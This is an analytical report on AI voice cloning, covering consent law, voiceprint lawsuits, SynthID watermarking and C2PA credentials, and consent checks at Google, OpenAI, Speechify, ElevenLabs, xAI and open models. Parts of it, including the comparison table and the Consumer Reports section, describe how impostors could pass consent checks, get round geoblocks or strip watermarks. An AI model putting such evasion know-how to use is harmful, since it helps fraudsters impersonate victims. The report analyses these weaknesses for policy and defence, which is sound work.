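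In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator ordered HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, to delete the voice records of about five million people who had not given explicit consent. HMRC had enrolled callers in a system that let them use their voice as a password, without giving them a proper chance to refuse.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines that a recorded oral statement can count as explicit consent if the person first received clear information and then specifically confirmed their agreement. Google's consent recording therefore takes an acceptable form, and it is better evidence than a ticked box because it is in the speaker's own voice.

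The content of the consent statement is a bigger obstacle. People must know who will use their data and for what, but the Chirp 3 statement doesn't name the developer. They must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but Google's guide gives speakers no way to do so. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, so a company that wanted to clone its receptionist's voice might need another legal basis or have to use a different voice.

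Voice cloning is possible under European law, since a developer could add the missing information to a separate form and honour any withdrawal of consent. The block therefore looks more like a precaution, because thousands of small customers might skip these steps.

### India

Of all the places on the list, India has the weakest legal explanation for being there. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but its main duties do not begin until May 2027 under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

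The act will require consent that is free, specific, informed and shown by a clear affirmative action. Speaking a sentence aloud should count as that action. The company will also have to provide a notice, in English or any of 22 Indian languages as the person chooses, explaining how to withdraw consent and how to complain. Whether a cloned voice contains a voiceprint will matter less than in Illinois, because the act has no special category for biometric data.

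Until then, rules from 2011 apply. They class "voice patterns" used for authentication as sensitive and require written consent, though the government later clarified that any electronic communication was enough. These rules have rarely caused problems for technology companies. Google Cloud publishes Chirp 3 consent statements for Bengali and English as spoken in India, which suggests that Google expected Indian speakers to use its earlier cloning service. The block may have another cause, perhaps India's recent rules on labelling synthetic media or its courts' protection of famous voices.

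### The voiceprint lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

Courts have not settled how voiceprint laws apply to AI that generates speech, but several cases could require them to decide. In December 2025, an Illinois woman sued Fireflies.AI, whose software transcribes online meetings and labels who is speaking. The complaint alleges that the software made voiceprints of everyone present, including people who never signed up for the service.

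Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* describes nine related lawsuits that people in Illinois who work with their voices filed in May 2026. They allege that companies derived voiceprints from publicly available recordings and used them to develop speaking or generative AI systems, without the notice, release, retention policy and security that BIPA requires. Each suit seeks to represent a larger group of people, and the allegations are unproven.

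The plaintiffs in these cases say that nobody asked for their consent, whereas Gemini's voice cloning does ask for it. But the courts may have to decide whether the data inside a speech generator is a voiceprint, and a ruling that it is would affect every cloning service. Yelovets identifies other points in dispute, including whether the defendant controlled the data and where the conduct took place. Location matters to Google's regional block because, if cloning a Chicago narrator's voice counts as conduct in Illinois wherever the developer is, blocking Illinois developers leaves much of the risk in place.

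In September 2026, a California judge dismissed a voiceprint case against Meta after finding that the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). A separate BIPA case continues.

The California ruling is encouraging for companies that can prove permission, and a consent recording is good proof. A recording is less useful in Illinois, where a company can lose even if the person agreed, because it did not obtain the agreement in the required form.

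### Rights in the sound of a voice

Biometric laws regulate data about a voice, while other laws protect people from imitation by any method. In 1988 a US appeals court ruled that Ford could be liable to the singer Bette Midler for hiring another singer to imitate her in a car advertisement. Listeners thought they were hearing Midler, though nobody had computed a voiceprint.

Tennessee extended this idea to AI with the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024. The act gives every individual a property right in their voice and covers a simulation if listeners can readily identify whose voice it is. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes or performs an unauthorised imitation. The right lasts for at least ten years after death, so an estate can control a dead person's voice, but Google's consent check can't recognise the estate's control. The act allows uses that the US Constitution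 protects as free speech, such as news and satire.

The act also makes a company liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. Gemini's speech models have many other uses, and the consent check helps Google to show that unauthorised cloning is not the purpose of this model. A website offering ready-made clones of pop stars would have a much weaker defence. Google does not block cloning in Tennessee, which suggests that laws against imitation are not its main concern in the United States.

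The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right nationwide. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025, with support from YouTube, which Google owns. It would let people license or forbid realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance, and would require online platforms to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint. Like the ELVIS Act, it targets tools designed mainly for unauthorised copying, so it usually would not cover a general speech model. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

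Older state laws can already apply to some AI companies. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, after hearing what they believed were clones of their voices. They said they had recorded the samples for people who promised only limited uses. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims but allowed claims under the state's privacy and consumer protection laws to continue. An audio match would not have helped them, because they had made the recordings willingly and were objecting to how the recordings were used afterward.

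India's courts have gone further against toolmakers. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh a temporary order against several defendants, some of whom offered AI versions of his voice. The court said that providing tools to convert any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. It did not limit this to tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying. The order is not a final judgment, but it might reasonably worry a company with a general cloning service more than the Tennessee law does.

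David Greene, a former host on the US radio network NPR, sued Google in January 2026, claiming that the male voice in its NotebookLM podcasts imitates his. No customer cloned that voice, and Google says it is based on a paid actor. If two people sound alike, a genuine consent recording from one of them does not settle whether the other has a claim.

### Whether the user or the toolmaker is liable

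The person who makes and uses an unauthorised clone is the easiest to hold liable. An advertiser who clones an actor's voice without permission could owe the actor damages in Tennessee and many other places, and Google's consent check would be no defence if the advertiser had bypassed it. Google makes customers responsible for securing the rights to a voice, but its contract with a customer can't remove the speaker's right to sue Google.

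Under biometric law, the toolmaker is often the more obvious defendant because it turns the recordings into an embedding. But a client key may contain the voice data itself, so a developer that stores one could also be subject to BIPA's rules on retention and security. A small company that chose client keys to protect its narrators' privacy might take on legal duties it had not expected.

European law divides responsibility by who makes the decisions. A publisher that decides to clone a narrator's voice for an audiobook is probably the "controller" of the data, with the main duty to obtain valid consent. Google would then be a "processor" acting on the publisher's instructions. But Google itself decides to compare the speakers, so it may be the controller for that step. Regulators can fine both companies.

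Voiceprint and voice-rights laws do little for the victim of a scam call. Suppose a criminal clones a woman's voice and uses it to take $10,000 from her mother. The daughter might have a claim over the use of her voice, if anyone can find the criminal or show that the toolmaker broke the law. The mother would have to sue for fraud or negligence instead, because the voice wasn't hers.

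## How cloned speech is marked as AI-generated

Google embeds the SynthID watermark in all audio from its Gemini models, and Constantin reported that the company also attaches signed metadata, called C2PA content credentials, to speech in cloned voices. If these marks survive, they can help anyone who checks for them find out later that a recording came from Google's software, but they don't stop anyone from making a clone or playing it over the phone.

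Google's developer guide to speech generation mentions neither mark and lists no setting for turning them off.

### How SynthID marks the sound

Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google places the audio watermark in the frequency components of the sound. Software can split a recording into frequencies, make some of them slightly louder or quieter in a secret pattern, and turn the result back into a sound wave. People hear no difference, but a detector that knows the pattern can find it.

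Google does not appear to have published the details of SynthID for audio. A much simpler watermark illustrates the principle. Let $x_i$ be the frequency values of a recording, $w_i$ a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, and $\alpha$ a small number that sets the strength of the mark. The marked recording is

$$y_i = x_i + \alpha w_i.$$

To check a recording with $N$ values of typical size $\sigma$, the detector computes

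$$z = \frac{1}{\sigma \sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i y_i.$$

The pluses and minuses roughly cancel in an unmarked recording, so $z$ stays near 0. If the recording is marked, they add up and $z$ averages about $\alpha\sqrt{N}/\sigma$, which grows with the length of the recording.

If the pattern is 2% as strong as the speech and the recording has 24,000 values a second, one second of marked audio would score 3.1 on average and ten seconds would score 9.8. With a threshold of 3.1, the detector would wrongly flag about one unmarked recording in 1,000. It would detect half of the marked one-second clips and nearly all of the ten-second ones.

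This also explains how a watermark can survive cutting and filtering. Cutting the ten-second clip in half would lower its average score to 6.9. Filtering out the top two-thirds of the full clip's frequencies, as an old-fashioned phone line would, lowers the score to 5.7, assuming the remaining frequencies are undamaged. Both scores are still well above the threshold. Speed changes are harder to handle because they shift the pattern, so the detector looks for each value in the wrong place.

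### How content credentials work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets the standard for this metadata. To make the credentials, a company's software writes a statement about the file, for example that AI generated it. It also computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature with the company's public certificate.

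Changing a single measurement of the sound produces a different hash. According to Google Cloud's *Content Credentials*, if someone changes a file with a tool that doesn't support C2PA, the file will fail validation. A tool that supports C2PA can record the change and sign the file again.

A failed validation at least shows the listener that something has changed. But the metadata is also easy to lose altogether, since ordinary software may leave it out when saving a new copy. That copy then looks like any other recording without credentials.

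Valid credentials can give a listener more information than a watermark can, such as which company signed the file and any later edits. They don't guarantee that the statement is true. Google has not documented what its credentials contain for a cloned voice, including whether they distinguish it from a preset voice. They may well omit the speaker's name, which Google's consent check doesn't establish.

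Google Cloud's July 2026 list of models that add content credentials includes two music models but no text-to-speech models. The list is older than Gemini's voice cloning, so it does not contradict Constantin's report.

### Raw audio and telephone formats

It is less clear whether credentials reach developers who use the API. Google's default WAV files have a 44-byte header, normally the smallest a WAV file has, which leaves no room for signed metadata. WAV files can also hold other data after the sound, so the credentials could go there.

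Google's advice to join clips by removing their headers makes this doubtful. If the credentials came after the audio data, they would stay in the joined file and play as noise. 10,000 bytes of metadata would produce about a fifth of a second of noise between two sentences. Google may have overlooked this problem, or it may add credentials only to files that people download from AI Studio. Both explanations are inferences, and a developer could check by examining one file.

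Developers can also request raw audio. It contains only the sound, so it can't hold credentials. This too is an inference, but it follows from the format. Raw audio is the default when a developer streams speech as the model generates it, as many voice agents would.

A company can store credentials on a server, separately from the recording. This would be little help to people who check recordings in Google's Gemini app, because Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* states that the app does not support remotely stored metadata.

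Mu-law and A-law are telephone formats, the first common in North America and Japan and the second in Europe. They store each measurement in 8 bits instead of 16. Mu-law does this by converting a measurement $x$ between −1 and 1 to

$$F(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1 + 255\,|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

and then rounding it. The formula keeps small differences between quiet sounds and discards them in loud ones. Developers can also lower the rate from 24,000 measurements a second to 8,000, which removes every frequency above 4,000 hertz. Together these changes reduce the audio from 384,000 bits a second to 64,000.

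Headerless mu-law and A-law audio has no place for credentials. The SynthID watermark should still be present, since Google says it marks every clip, but rounding and the loss of some frequencies would probably weaken it. Google does not say whether it adds the watermark before or after the conversion, or how often its detector finds the watermark in telephone audio.

### What survives editing, re-recording and a phone call

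| What happens to the recording | SynthID | Content credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Survives | Survive |
| Someone compresses it moderately | Usually survives, according to Google | Fail validation or disappear, unless the tool supports C2PA |
| Someone compresses it heavily or edits it many times | Google warns that its detector may miss the mark | Fail validation or disappear, unless every tool supports C2PA |
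| Someone plays it through a loudspeaker and records it again | May survive in a weaker form (inference) | Disappear (inference) |
| Someone plays it during a phone call | May survive in a weaker form (inference) | Disappear (inference) |
| A developer requests raw or headerless telephone audio | Should be present (inference) | Have no place in the audio (inference) |

When a scammer plays a clip into a phone call, the network carries only the sound, so the credentials attached to the file don't reach the victim. The SynthID watermark is part of the sound and might get through, but the audio may first pass through a loudspeaker, a microphone and more than one round of compression, which could damage the watermark.

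### Tests of audio watermarks

Researchers have tested several other audio watermarks. *WavMark* hides a message in the recording. *AudioSeal* marks sound so that a detector can find which parts are synthetic. *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking* (2026) also describes Timbre Watermarking, which protects a recording before anyone clones it. If someone clones the marked recording, a detector can find the watermark in the cloned speech.

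A test usually starts with marked recordings, changes each one in a controlled way and counts how often the detector still finds the mark. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) is a good example of the design. It applies a watermark to the audio tokens of four speech and music generators, then subjects the output to these changes:

| Class of distortion | Setting in the test | Rough everyday equivalent |
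|---|---|---|
| Lost frequencies | Removes those above 3,000 hertz, or those below 1,000 | A poor phone line or a tiny loudspeaker |
| Compression | MP3 at 64,000 bits a second | A small podcast file |
| Noise | Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 | Faint hiss |
| Smoothing | Reduces rapid variations in the sound | A muffled recording |
| Speed | Plays the audio 1.1 times as fast | A video that someone has sped up |
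| Timing | Shifts the start by an eighth or half of a frame, the short slice of sound that one set of tokens represents | An edit at the start of a clip |
| Cutting | Keeps 50% of the recording | An excerpt on social media |

The 3,000-hertz filter removes more high frequencies than telephone audio sampled 8,000 times a second, which has a limit of 4,000 hertz. But none of these changes reproduces a whole phone call, which damages audio in several ways at once.

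Neural codecs threaten watermarks more than ordinary compression does. A neural codec converts speech into a short sequence of tokens, then regenerates the sound from them with a neural network. It preserves what matters to a listener, so it can discard a watermark designed to go unnoticed. *CRAW* (2026) reports that codec attacks "collapse current methods". Its own watermark, trained on distorted audio and equipped with an error-correcting code, was the most robust against these attacks.

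*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) instead puts the watermark into the codec's internal representation of the sound. The researchers compared it with AudioSeal and WavMark after repeated and low-quality passes through a codec called EnCodec, and also tested two codecs that were new to their system. They found their watermark more robust than the others under EnCodec, but their summary doesn't report the same advantage for the other two codecs. If calling apps and social networks adopt neural codecs, ordinary users may damage watermarks this way without meaning to.

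Watermarks also have to withstand attempts to remove them. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) found that an attacker could remove leading watermarks with little loss of sound quality and no knowledge of how they worked. The finding applies to post-hoc watermarks, which are added to finished audio. Google has not made clear whether SynthID for audio is one of these. The same paper argues that watermarks still tend to be more reliable than detectors that try to identify synthetic speech without relying on a watermark.

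SynthID does not appear to be among the audio watermarks in these tests, so the results suggest how hard the problem is in general but don't measure Google's product. Google DeepMind evaluated the image version in *SynthID-Image* (2025). One variant detected 99.72% of marked images under the worst-case changes tested, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. Google does not appear to have published comparable figures for audio, and the image results don't cover distortions specific to audio, such as those from a phone call.

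Independent researchers would struggle to test SynthID at a useful scale. The Gemini app allows about ten audio checks a day, so one person would need about 100 days to check 1,000 clips. Google's separate website for checking recordings also has a daily limit and bans automated bulk checks.

Published tests are lacking, but the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, warns in a guide for journalists about tools that their makers claim can remove SynthID.

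### Who can check a recording

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public in early October 2026, two weeks after it released voice cloning. Kohli (2026) announced the change on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, though Rijo dates the opening to 6 October. Google had limited the site to selected testers, including journalists and researchers.

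Users must sign in to Google's detection site with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, a requirement Simons (2026) confirmed with the company for *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. They can upload audio in six formats, including WAV, MP3 and M4A. The site detects SynthID in output from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says Apple will join them soon.

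For audio, the site highlights the segments where it finds the watermark. This could reveal a single cloned sentence inserted into a genuine interview. Google deletes the upload after giving the result but keeps a media signature, a kind of fingerprint of the file, for 24 hours.

The Gemini app also checks for SynthID, but only in output from Google's own AI. It accepts audio files under an hour long and up to 100 megabytes. The app can also read content credentials on the web and Android, with an iPhone version due later. Search and Chrome can check for the watermark too, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. SecurityBrief reports that Google Cloud is launching a detection service that organisations can use from their own software.

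| Result | What it means for a recording of a voice |
|---|---|
| SynthID found | AI from a participating company probably generated or edited at least part of it |
| SynthID not found | It may be genuine, come from another company's AI, or have lost its watermark |
| Valid credentials | The file has not changed since the named company signed it |
| Invalid credentials | Someone may have edited it, or the software may not support that version |
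| No credentials | Almost nothing, since many genuine and synthetic recordings have none |

Google gives inconsistent advice on what it means when the detector finds no watermark. On its help page for the Gemini app, it says that an image or video without SynthID did not come from Google's AI, but warns further down that many alterations can remove the mark. The better guide is the detector website, where Google says more cautiously that a negative result does not entirely rule out AI. Google also admits that in very rare cases the detector finds a watermark in unmarked content.

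Finding a SynthID watermark doesn't show that anyone has done something wrong, since an audiobook that its narrator approved carries the same watermark as a fake ransom message. It also doesn't establish that the voice is a clone, because SynthID marks preset voices too.

### What the marks can do for a victim

A mother who answers a scam call in her daughter's cloned voice can't hear the watermark. Her phone or the network would have to detect it in the telephone audio and alert her before she paid. The checks Google describes work on files and online media, and Google mentions none for live calls.

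She has a better chance with a voicemail, because she can upload it before she replies. Even then, only a positive result would help her. If the detector found nothing and she took that as proof that her daughter had left the message, she would be worse off than if she hadn't checked.

Social networks and other platforms are better able to detect cloned speech because they receive a file and can examine it before many people hear it. A platform could look for SynthID in an advertisement with a celebrity's voice, and then ask the advertiser for proof of permission. It would need access to a detector that allows large numbers of checks, which the public website does not.

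Police and fraud investigators can use a positive result to narrow the search to a few companies. If Google's AI made the recording, they could ask Google which customer generated it. Google keeps prompts and output for 55 days, so it may find a matching request if they ask within that time. It is unclear whether the watermark identifies the customer. If it doesn't, Google might have to search its records for the words or the sound of the message.

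Criminals can avoid SynthID by using a cloning tool that doesn't add it, so marking is most useful against other people. These include people who use Gemini carelessly and those who want to mislead an audience without breaking into anything, for example with a fake political speech.

### The marking duty in the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The technical solutions they use must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but the act does not specify a particular watermark.

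The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 December that the duty, including for audio, had taken effect for these older systems. Google released its two new speech models in September, so the postponement probably never applied to them. Google might have argued that they were part of an older system, but the postponement has now ended for those too.

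Conventus Law, discussing draft guidelines from May 2026, explained that providers must make a means of detection available to other people as well as mark their output, and that the rule covers specialised tools such as voice cloners. Google's public detector serves this purpose for SynthID.

The EU has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally calls for more than one layer of marking. Google's two marks fit this approach well when cloned speech comes in a file with credentials. Raw audio may have only SynthID, and Constantin mentions no credentials for preset or designed voices. Using only SynthID does not necessarily break the law, because companies can comply without following the code.

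Google blocks voice cloning in Europe, but the EU AI Act's labelling duty can still apply to companies elsewhere if their AI's output reaches people in the EU. It may therefore cover an audiobook that an American publisher makes with a cloned voice and sells in Spain. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, would probably be the regulator. The July 2026 amendment to the act, published on EUR-Lex, gives that office exclusive supervision of most AI systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Whether Gemini's speech models qualify depends partly on how they relate to the rest of Gemini, which Google has not explained in detail.

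Under separate parts of Article 50, a publisher that uses a realistic clone may have to label it as a deepfake, and companies must ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that a spoken notice can inform someone on the phone, who wouldn't hear an inaudible watermark. A company whose voice agent uses a cloned voice could therefore have it introduce itself as AI at the start of each call.

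## Consent checks at other voice-cloning services and in open models

Google's consent check is stricter than some companies' and looser than others'. Some services let a customer clone a voice after ticking a box, while others make the speaker read aloud a phrase the company has just chosen. People who download a model and run it themselves usually face no check, so someone Google refuses may be able to make the clone elsewhere.

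### Promises from the customer

ElevenLabs, whose software made the clones in several of the listening tests described earlier, offers two kinds of cloning. For the quicker kind, ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* tells customers to supply a minute or two of audio, confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice, and save it. The confirmation shows only what the customer claimed, so it may make an honest customer think twice but gives a fraudster no reason not to lie.

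On another page, ElevenLabs says that both kinds of cloning include a check of the speaker's voice, but the steps in its guide don't include one. Its reference page for developers, *Create IVC voice*, lists the name and audio files they must send, but no consent recording. ElevenLabs may check some instant clones after the upload, but ticking a box is probably enough for many of them.

Speechify, best known for software that reads documents aloud, used to ask developers for the speaker's full name and email address, which an impostor could look up or invent. According to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company stopped using this method on 23 September 2026, the day Google announced its own voice cloning. Speechify normally gives developers 12 months to adapt to such a change, but it allowed much less time because it considered cloning without a check on the speaker's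 agreement "a safety liability". Existing clones still work, including any made without the speaker's permission.

### Fixed consent statements and approved customers

OpenAI's procedure is the closest to Google's. The developer uploads a consent recording and then a voice sample of up to 60 seconds, and OpenAI refuses to create the voice if the speakers don't match. In the consent recording, the speaker must read a fixed sentence in one of 16 languages, and the recording is rejected if the wording differs at all. Apart from the company's name, the English sentence is almost identical to the one Google Cloud uses for Chirp 3. Because the sentence names the company, someone who steals a consent recording made for Google can't submit it to OpenAI.

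OpenAI lets a developer use one consent recording for several clones, so the recording doesn't show that the speaker agreed to each of them. But OpenAI does not accept a recording from another project.

OpenAI also limits who can clone a voice. Customers have to ask its sales team for access, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings. Any API customer can design a voice from a written description, with a limit of 100.

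Microsoft's consent statement has blanks for the names of the speaker and the company that will use the voice, so a recording made for one publisher would be poor evidence of consent if another publisher submitted it. Google's Chirp 3 statement lacks this protection.

Developers must apply to use Microsoft's personal voice API, though some customers can try a demonstration without applying. Microsoft also restricts Custom Neural Voice, another of its cloning products. A Microsoft moderator, replying to a question from Amrutha M (2026) in *Custom Avatar*, said the company must review and approve each customer before they can use it.

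By approving customers, a provider learns something about them but doesn't verify whose voice is in the recording. Approval is still a serious obstacle for a fraudster who needs a voice the same day. It also excludes honest people, such as a patient who wants to save their own voice and has no company to apply through.

### Phrases chosen for each request

In Speechify's new procedure, the developer sends Speechify the speaker's full name when the speaker is ready to record, and receives a phrase that expires soon afterwards and works only once. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer uploads the recording with a separate voice sample of 10 to 30 seconds.

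Speechify's software transcribes the recording, compares the words with the phrase, and checks that the speaker is the person in the sample. An agent therefore can't read the phrase for an actor, even with the actor's signed permission. Speechify's *Create Voice* adds that the company keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

According to Speechify's *Voice Cloning API*, a failed attempt uses up the phrase, so an impostor can't keep editing one recording until it passes. Speechify tells the developer whether the problem was the words, the speaker or the recording quality. This feedback helps an honest customer more than Google's guide does, but it also shows an impostor what to fix.

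The main advantage of Speechify's random phrase over Google's documented procedure is that an old consent recording won't work. A cloned voice could still read the phrase, as it could any random phrase, and Speechify's documentation mentions no test for synthetic speech.

ElevenLabs uses a similar check for professional cloning, its slower service, which trains a model on at least 30 minutes of audio. According to Fora Soft, a software development company, the customer must read a displayed text aloud within a time limit. ElevenLabs then compares that recording with the uploaded samples. ElevenLabs admits that the check can't guarantee that the samples belong to the customer, only that the customer was present and took part.

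ElevenLabs also restricts professional cloning to the customer's own voice, even if another person consents to being cloned (*Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*). A narrator who wants to work for a publisher must create the clone in their own account and share it through a private link. In Google's procedure, the publisher's account holds the voice instead.

Customers who repeatedly fail the check can try again after 24 hours or contact support, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*. They can also submit documents and ask for a manual review, as ElevenLabs' *Request PVC manual verification* explains. A manual review could help someone whose illness has changed their voice.

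xAI, the developer of the Grok models, combines a passphrase with a comparison of speakers. In its announcement, xAI's *Custom Voices*, the company says that its software transcribes the phrase in real time and compares speaker embeddings from the two recordings. It concludes that nobody can clone a voice from an existing recording. The example phrase is "My voice is my key", and xAI doesn't say whether every customer gets the same one. If they do, an attacker could prepare a recording in advance.

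The passphrase may not apply to every customer. In a developer guide of the same name, xAI says that customers on its Enterprise plan can create voices through the API and need to send only an audio file. xAI may rely on its contracts with these customers instead of the passphrase. This route might also explain why xAI suggests making voices for people who have already lost their speech and so couldn't read a passphrase aloud. Cloning is available only in the United States, except Illinois.

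| Check | Where it applies | What passing it shows | How an impostor might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | ElevenLabs instant cloning, according to its guide | The customer claimed to have permission | By lying |
| Consent recording matched to the sample, with no published wording | Google's Gemini | The two recordings have matching voices | With a clone or an old consent recording, or with any second clip of the target if Google doesn't check the words |
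| Fixed statement matched to the sample | OpenAI; Google's Chirp 3 | A matching voice has read the statement at some time | With a clone or an old consent recording |
| Passphrase matched to the sample | xAI's web console | A matching voice read the phrase | With a clone, or a prepared recording if the phrase never changes |
| New phrase matched to the sample | Speechify's API; ElevenLabs professional cloning | A matching voice read words chosen for that request | With a clone that can read the phrase in time |
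| Manual review of documents | ElevenLabs professional cloning, on request | Staff found the evidence convincing | With forged documents |
| Approved customers only | OpenAI; Microsoft; xAI's API | The provider accepted the customer | By misleading the provider or stealing an approved customer's API key |

Companies can combine these checks. OpenAI requires a fixed statement and limits access to approved customers, and this combination may well stop more fraud than a new phrase that anyone can request. No provider in the table appears to have published figures that would show whether it does.

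### The Consumer Reports assessment of six products

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice-cloning services in March 2025. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, described the method to a US Senate subcommittee. The researchers chose companies that offered free or cheap tools and had a range of safeguards, then tried to clone a colleague's voice from audio anyone could have found online.

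Testers easily cloned voices with four of the six companies' products (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), which asked only for a ticked box or a similar promise. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder by requiring the customer to speak a specific phrase. Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo and Descript required only a name, an email address or both to open an account.

NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI required customers to record the voice live, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a consent statement, which was harder to fake because an attacker would first have needed to clone the voice with another service. Requiring a live recording seems to add little protection unless the company also checks the words spoken.

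The assessment is a good test of what an ordinary customer could do in early 2025, but it can't show what share of the industry lacked safeguards, because Consumer Reports chose the six companies partly for their differing practices. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* also notes that the assessment relied on information from the companies and that some didn't respond.

Consumer Reports recommended that speakers read a unique script. It also wanted companies to collect credit card details, watermark the audio and offer a tool to detect it, and block clones of famous people. It argued that software should refuse phrases common in scams and that companies should consider supervising cloning instead of leaving it to customers. Google has since introduced voice cloning with a watermark and a public detector, but its speech guide does not describe a unique script or a block on famous voices.

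### What those companies have changed

Speechify has made the clearest change, but the company was slow to make it, and it may not cover all of its products. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles prepared in July, describes tests of Speechify's consumer products. The products displayed a script for the speaker to read but accepted any words. Customers could also skip the script by uploading a file.

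The students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and generated the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify's voices also read a script in which a grandchild begs for $5,000 in bail money. The complaint is advocacy, but these tests are simple enough for others to repeat.

Speechify introduced its single-use phrases for developers less than two months later. Its migration guide covers the API and does not mention the complaint, so the consumer products may still work as the students described. Speechify also blocks cloning through the API in some places, but it judges location by the IP address of the server sending the request, so a developer in a blocked place could probably use a server elsewhere.

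The evidence on ElevenLabs is mixed. Its guide still describes the tick box that Consumer Reports criticised. Fora Soft reports that ElevenLabs blocks attempts to clone celebrities and politicians, and that since 26 October 2026 employees have needed their company's permission to create clones in a shared workspace. This rule helps employers control their staff but doesn't stop a fraudster who has their own account.

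Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025. It is unclear whether Descript, Resemble AI or Lovo has changed its consent checks since the assessment.

### Open-weight models

Several open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to download and run, can clone a voice from a short clip. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, released in January 2026, needs about three seconds of speech. Its larger version has fewer than two billion weights, so it can run on a good gaming computer. Resemble AI released an open model called Chatterbox in 2025, even though the company's hosted service required live recording.

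Once someone has downloaded an open voice-cloning model, nothing in the weights verifies that the speaker consented. A licence may forbid impersonation, but the developer won't know anyone has broken it unless the audio turns up.

Developers can put safeguards in the code surrounding a model, but a user who can edit that code can remove them. Chatterbox adds a watermark to its output, which could help identify a clone made by somebody who left the code alone. In a demonstration by Hugging Face, the model starts only after software recognises a spoken consent phrase. This check is useful for an honest company building a service on an open model, but a fraudster can run the model without it.

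A stronger option is for a developer to publish the speech generator with preset voices but keep the speaker encoder private. Outsiders would then have to build a replacement encoder before they could clone anyone's voice, and only a few would have the skill. This also prevents legitimate cloning, so developers who want to advertise the feature have little reason to withhold the encoder.

Withdrawing a model after its release doesn't work well. Microsoft released the open speech model VibeVoice in August 2025 and took down its code the next month after finding that people had misused it, but others had already made copies, which remained available.

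People who don't want to run a model themselves can also use hosted services that show little sign of a consent check. Opper resells access to other companies' models, including a speech model from Mistral. Its *Create Voice* explains how to clone a voice from a few seconds of speech and lists no field for consent. Opper says it doesn't store the sample, which is good for the privacy of people who clone their own voices but leaves investigators with less evidence.

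### Whether a strict check only moves abusers elsewhere

A criminal who wants a convincing voice clone probably doesn't care whose software makes it. If Google refuses, the criminal can use an open model or a service that only asks users to tick a box to confirm consent. The victim still gets the scam call, while Google's honest customers have to make consent recordings and the check wrongly rejects some of them. On this argument, a strict check at one company protects that company's reputation but does little to protect anyone else.

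The argument is strongest if nearly every refused impostor finds another tool and the new clone works just as well. Suppose Google refuses $B$ impostors, each with a chance $s$ of defrauding somebody using a Gemini clone. If a share $d$ of them get a clone elsewhere, and that clone succeeds with chance $s'$, the number of frauds Google prevents is

$$B(s - d s').$$

This example again uses invented numbers. If Gemini clones succeeded 10% of the time, the 198 impostors refused in the earlier illustration would have committed about 20 frauds. If 90% of them found another tool and succeeded 8% of the time, they would commit about 14. If all of them moved and the new clones were equally good, Google would prevent none of the frauds.

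Nobody appears to have measured $d$ or $s'$. The best evidence for the displacement argument is that alternatives exist, as Consumer Reports and the law students showed by using them. This proves that a refused impostor could go elsewhere, but it doesn't establish how many would.

An easy, reliable service attracts people who would struggle to install a model. Brookman told the senators that scammers used commercial tools rather than creating their own in the vast majority of the cases he described. The magician who made the Biden robocall also used a cheap commercial service.

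This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Criminals had little reason to learn harder methods while commercial services required only a ticked box to confirm consent, and downloading an open model is much easier than creating one. One skilled person could also build a simple website that runs an open model and charge others to use it. The listening tests described earlier didn't compare Gemini's clones with those of open models, so it is unclear how much worse criminals' clones would be if they switched to open models.

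A hosted service can keep records useful to investigators that a model on a private computer does not. ElevenLabs says it can trace all audio from its models to the user who generated it, and Speechify keeps the consent recording. An impostor who tries to pass a check in their own voice gives the company a sample of that voice, along with a clip of the person they wanted to imitate. If the company keeps these files, they can help the police even when it refuses the request.

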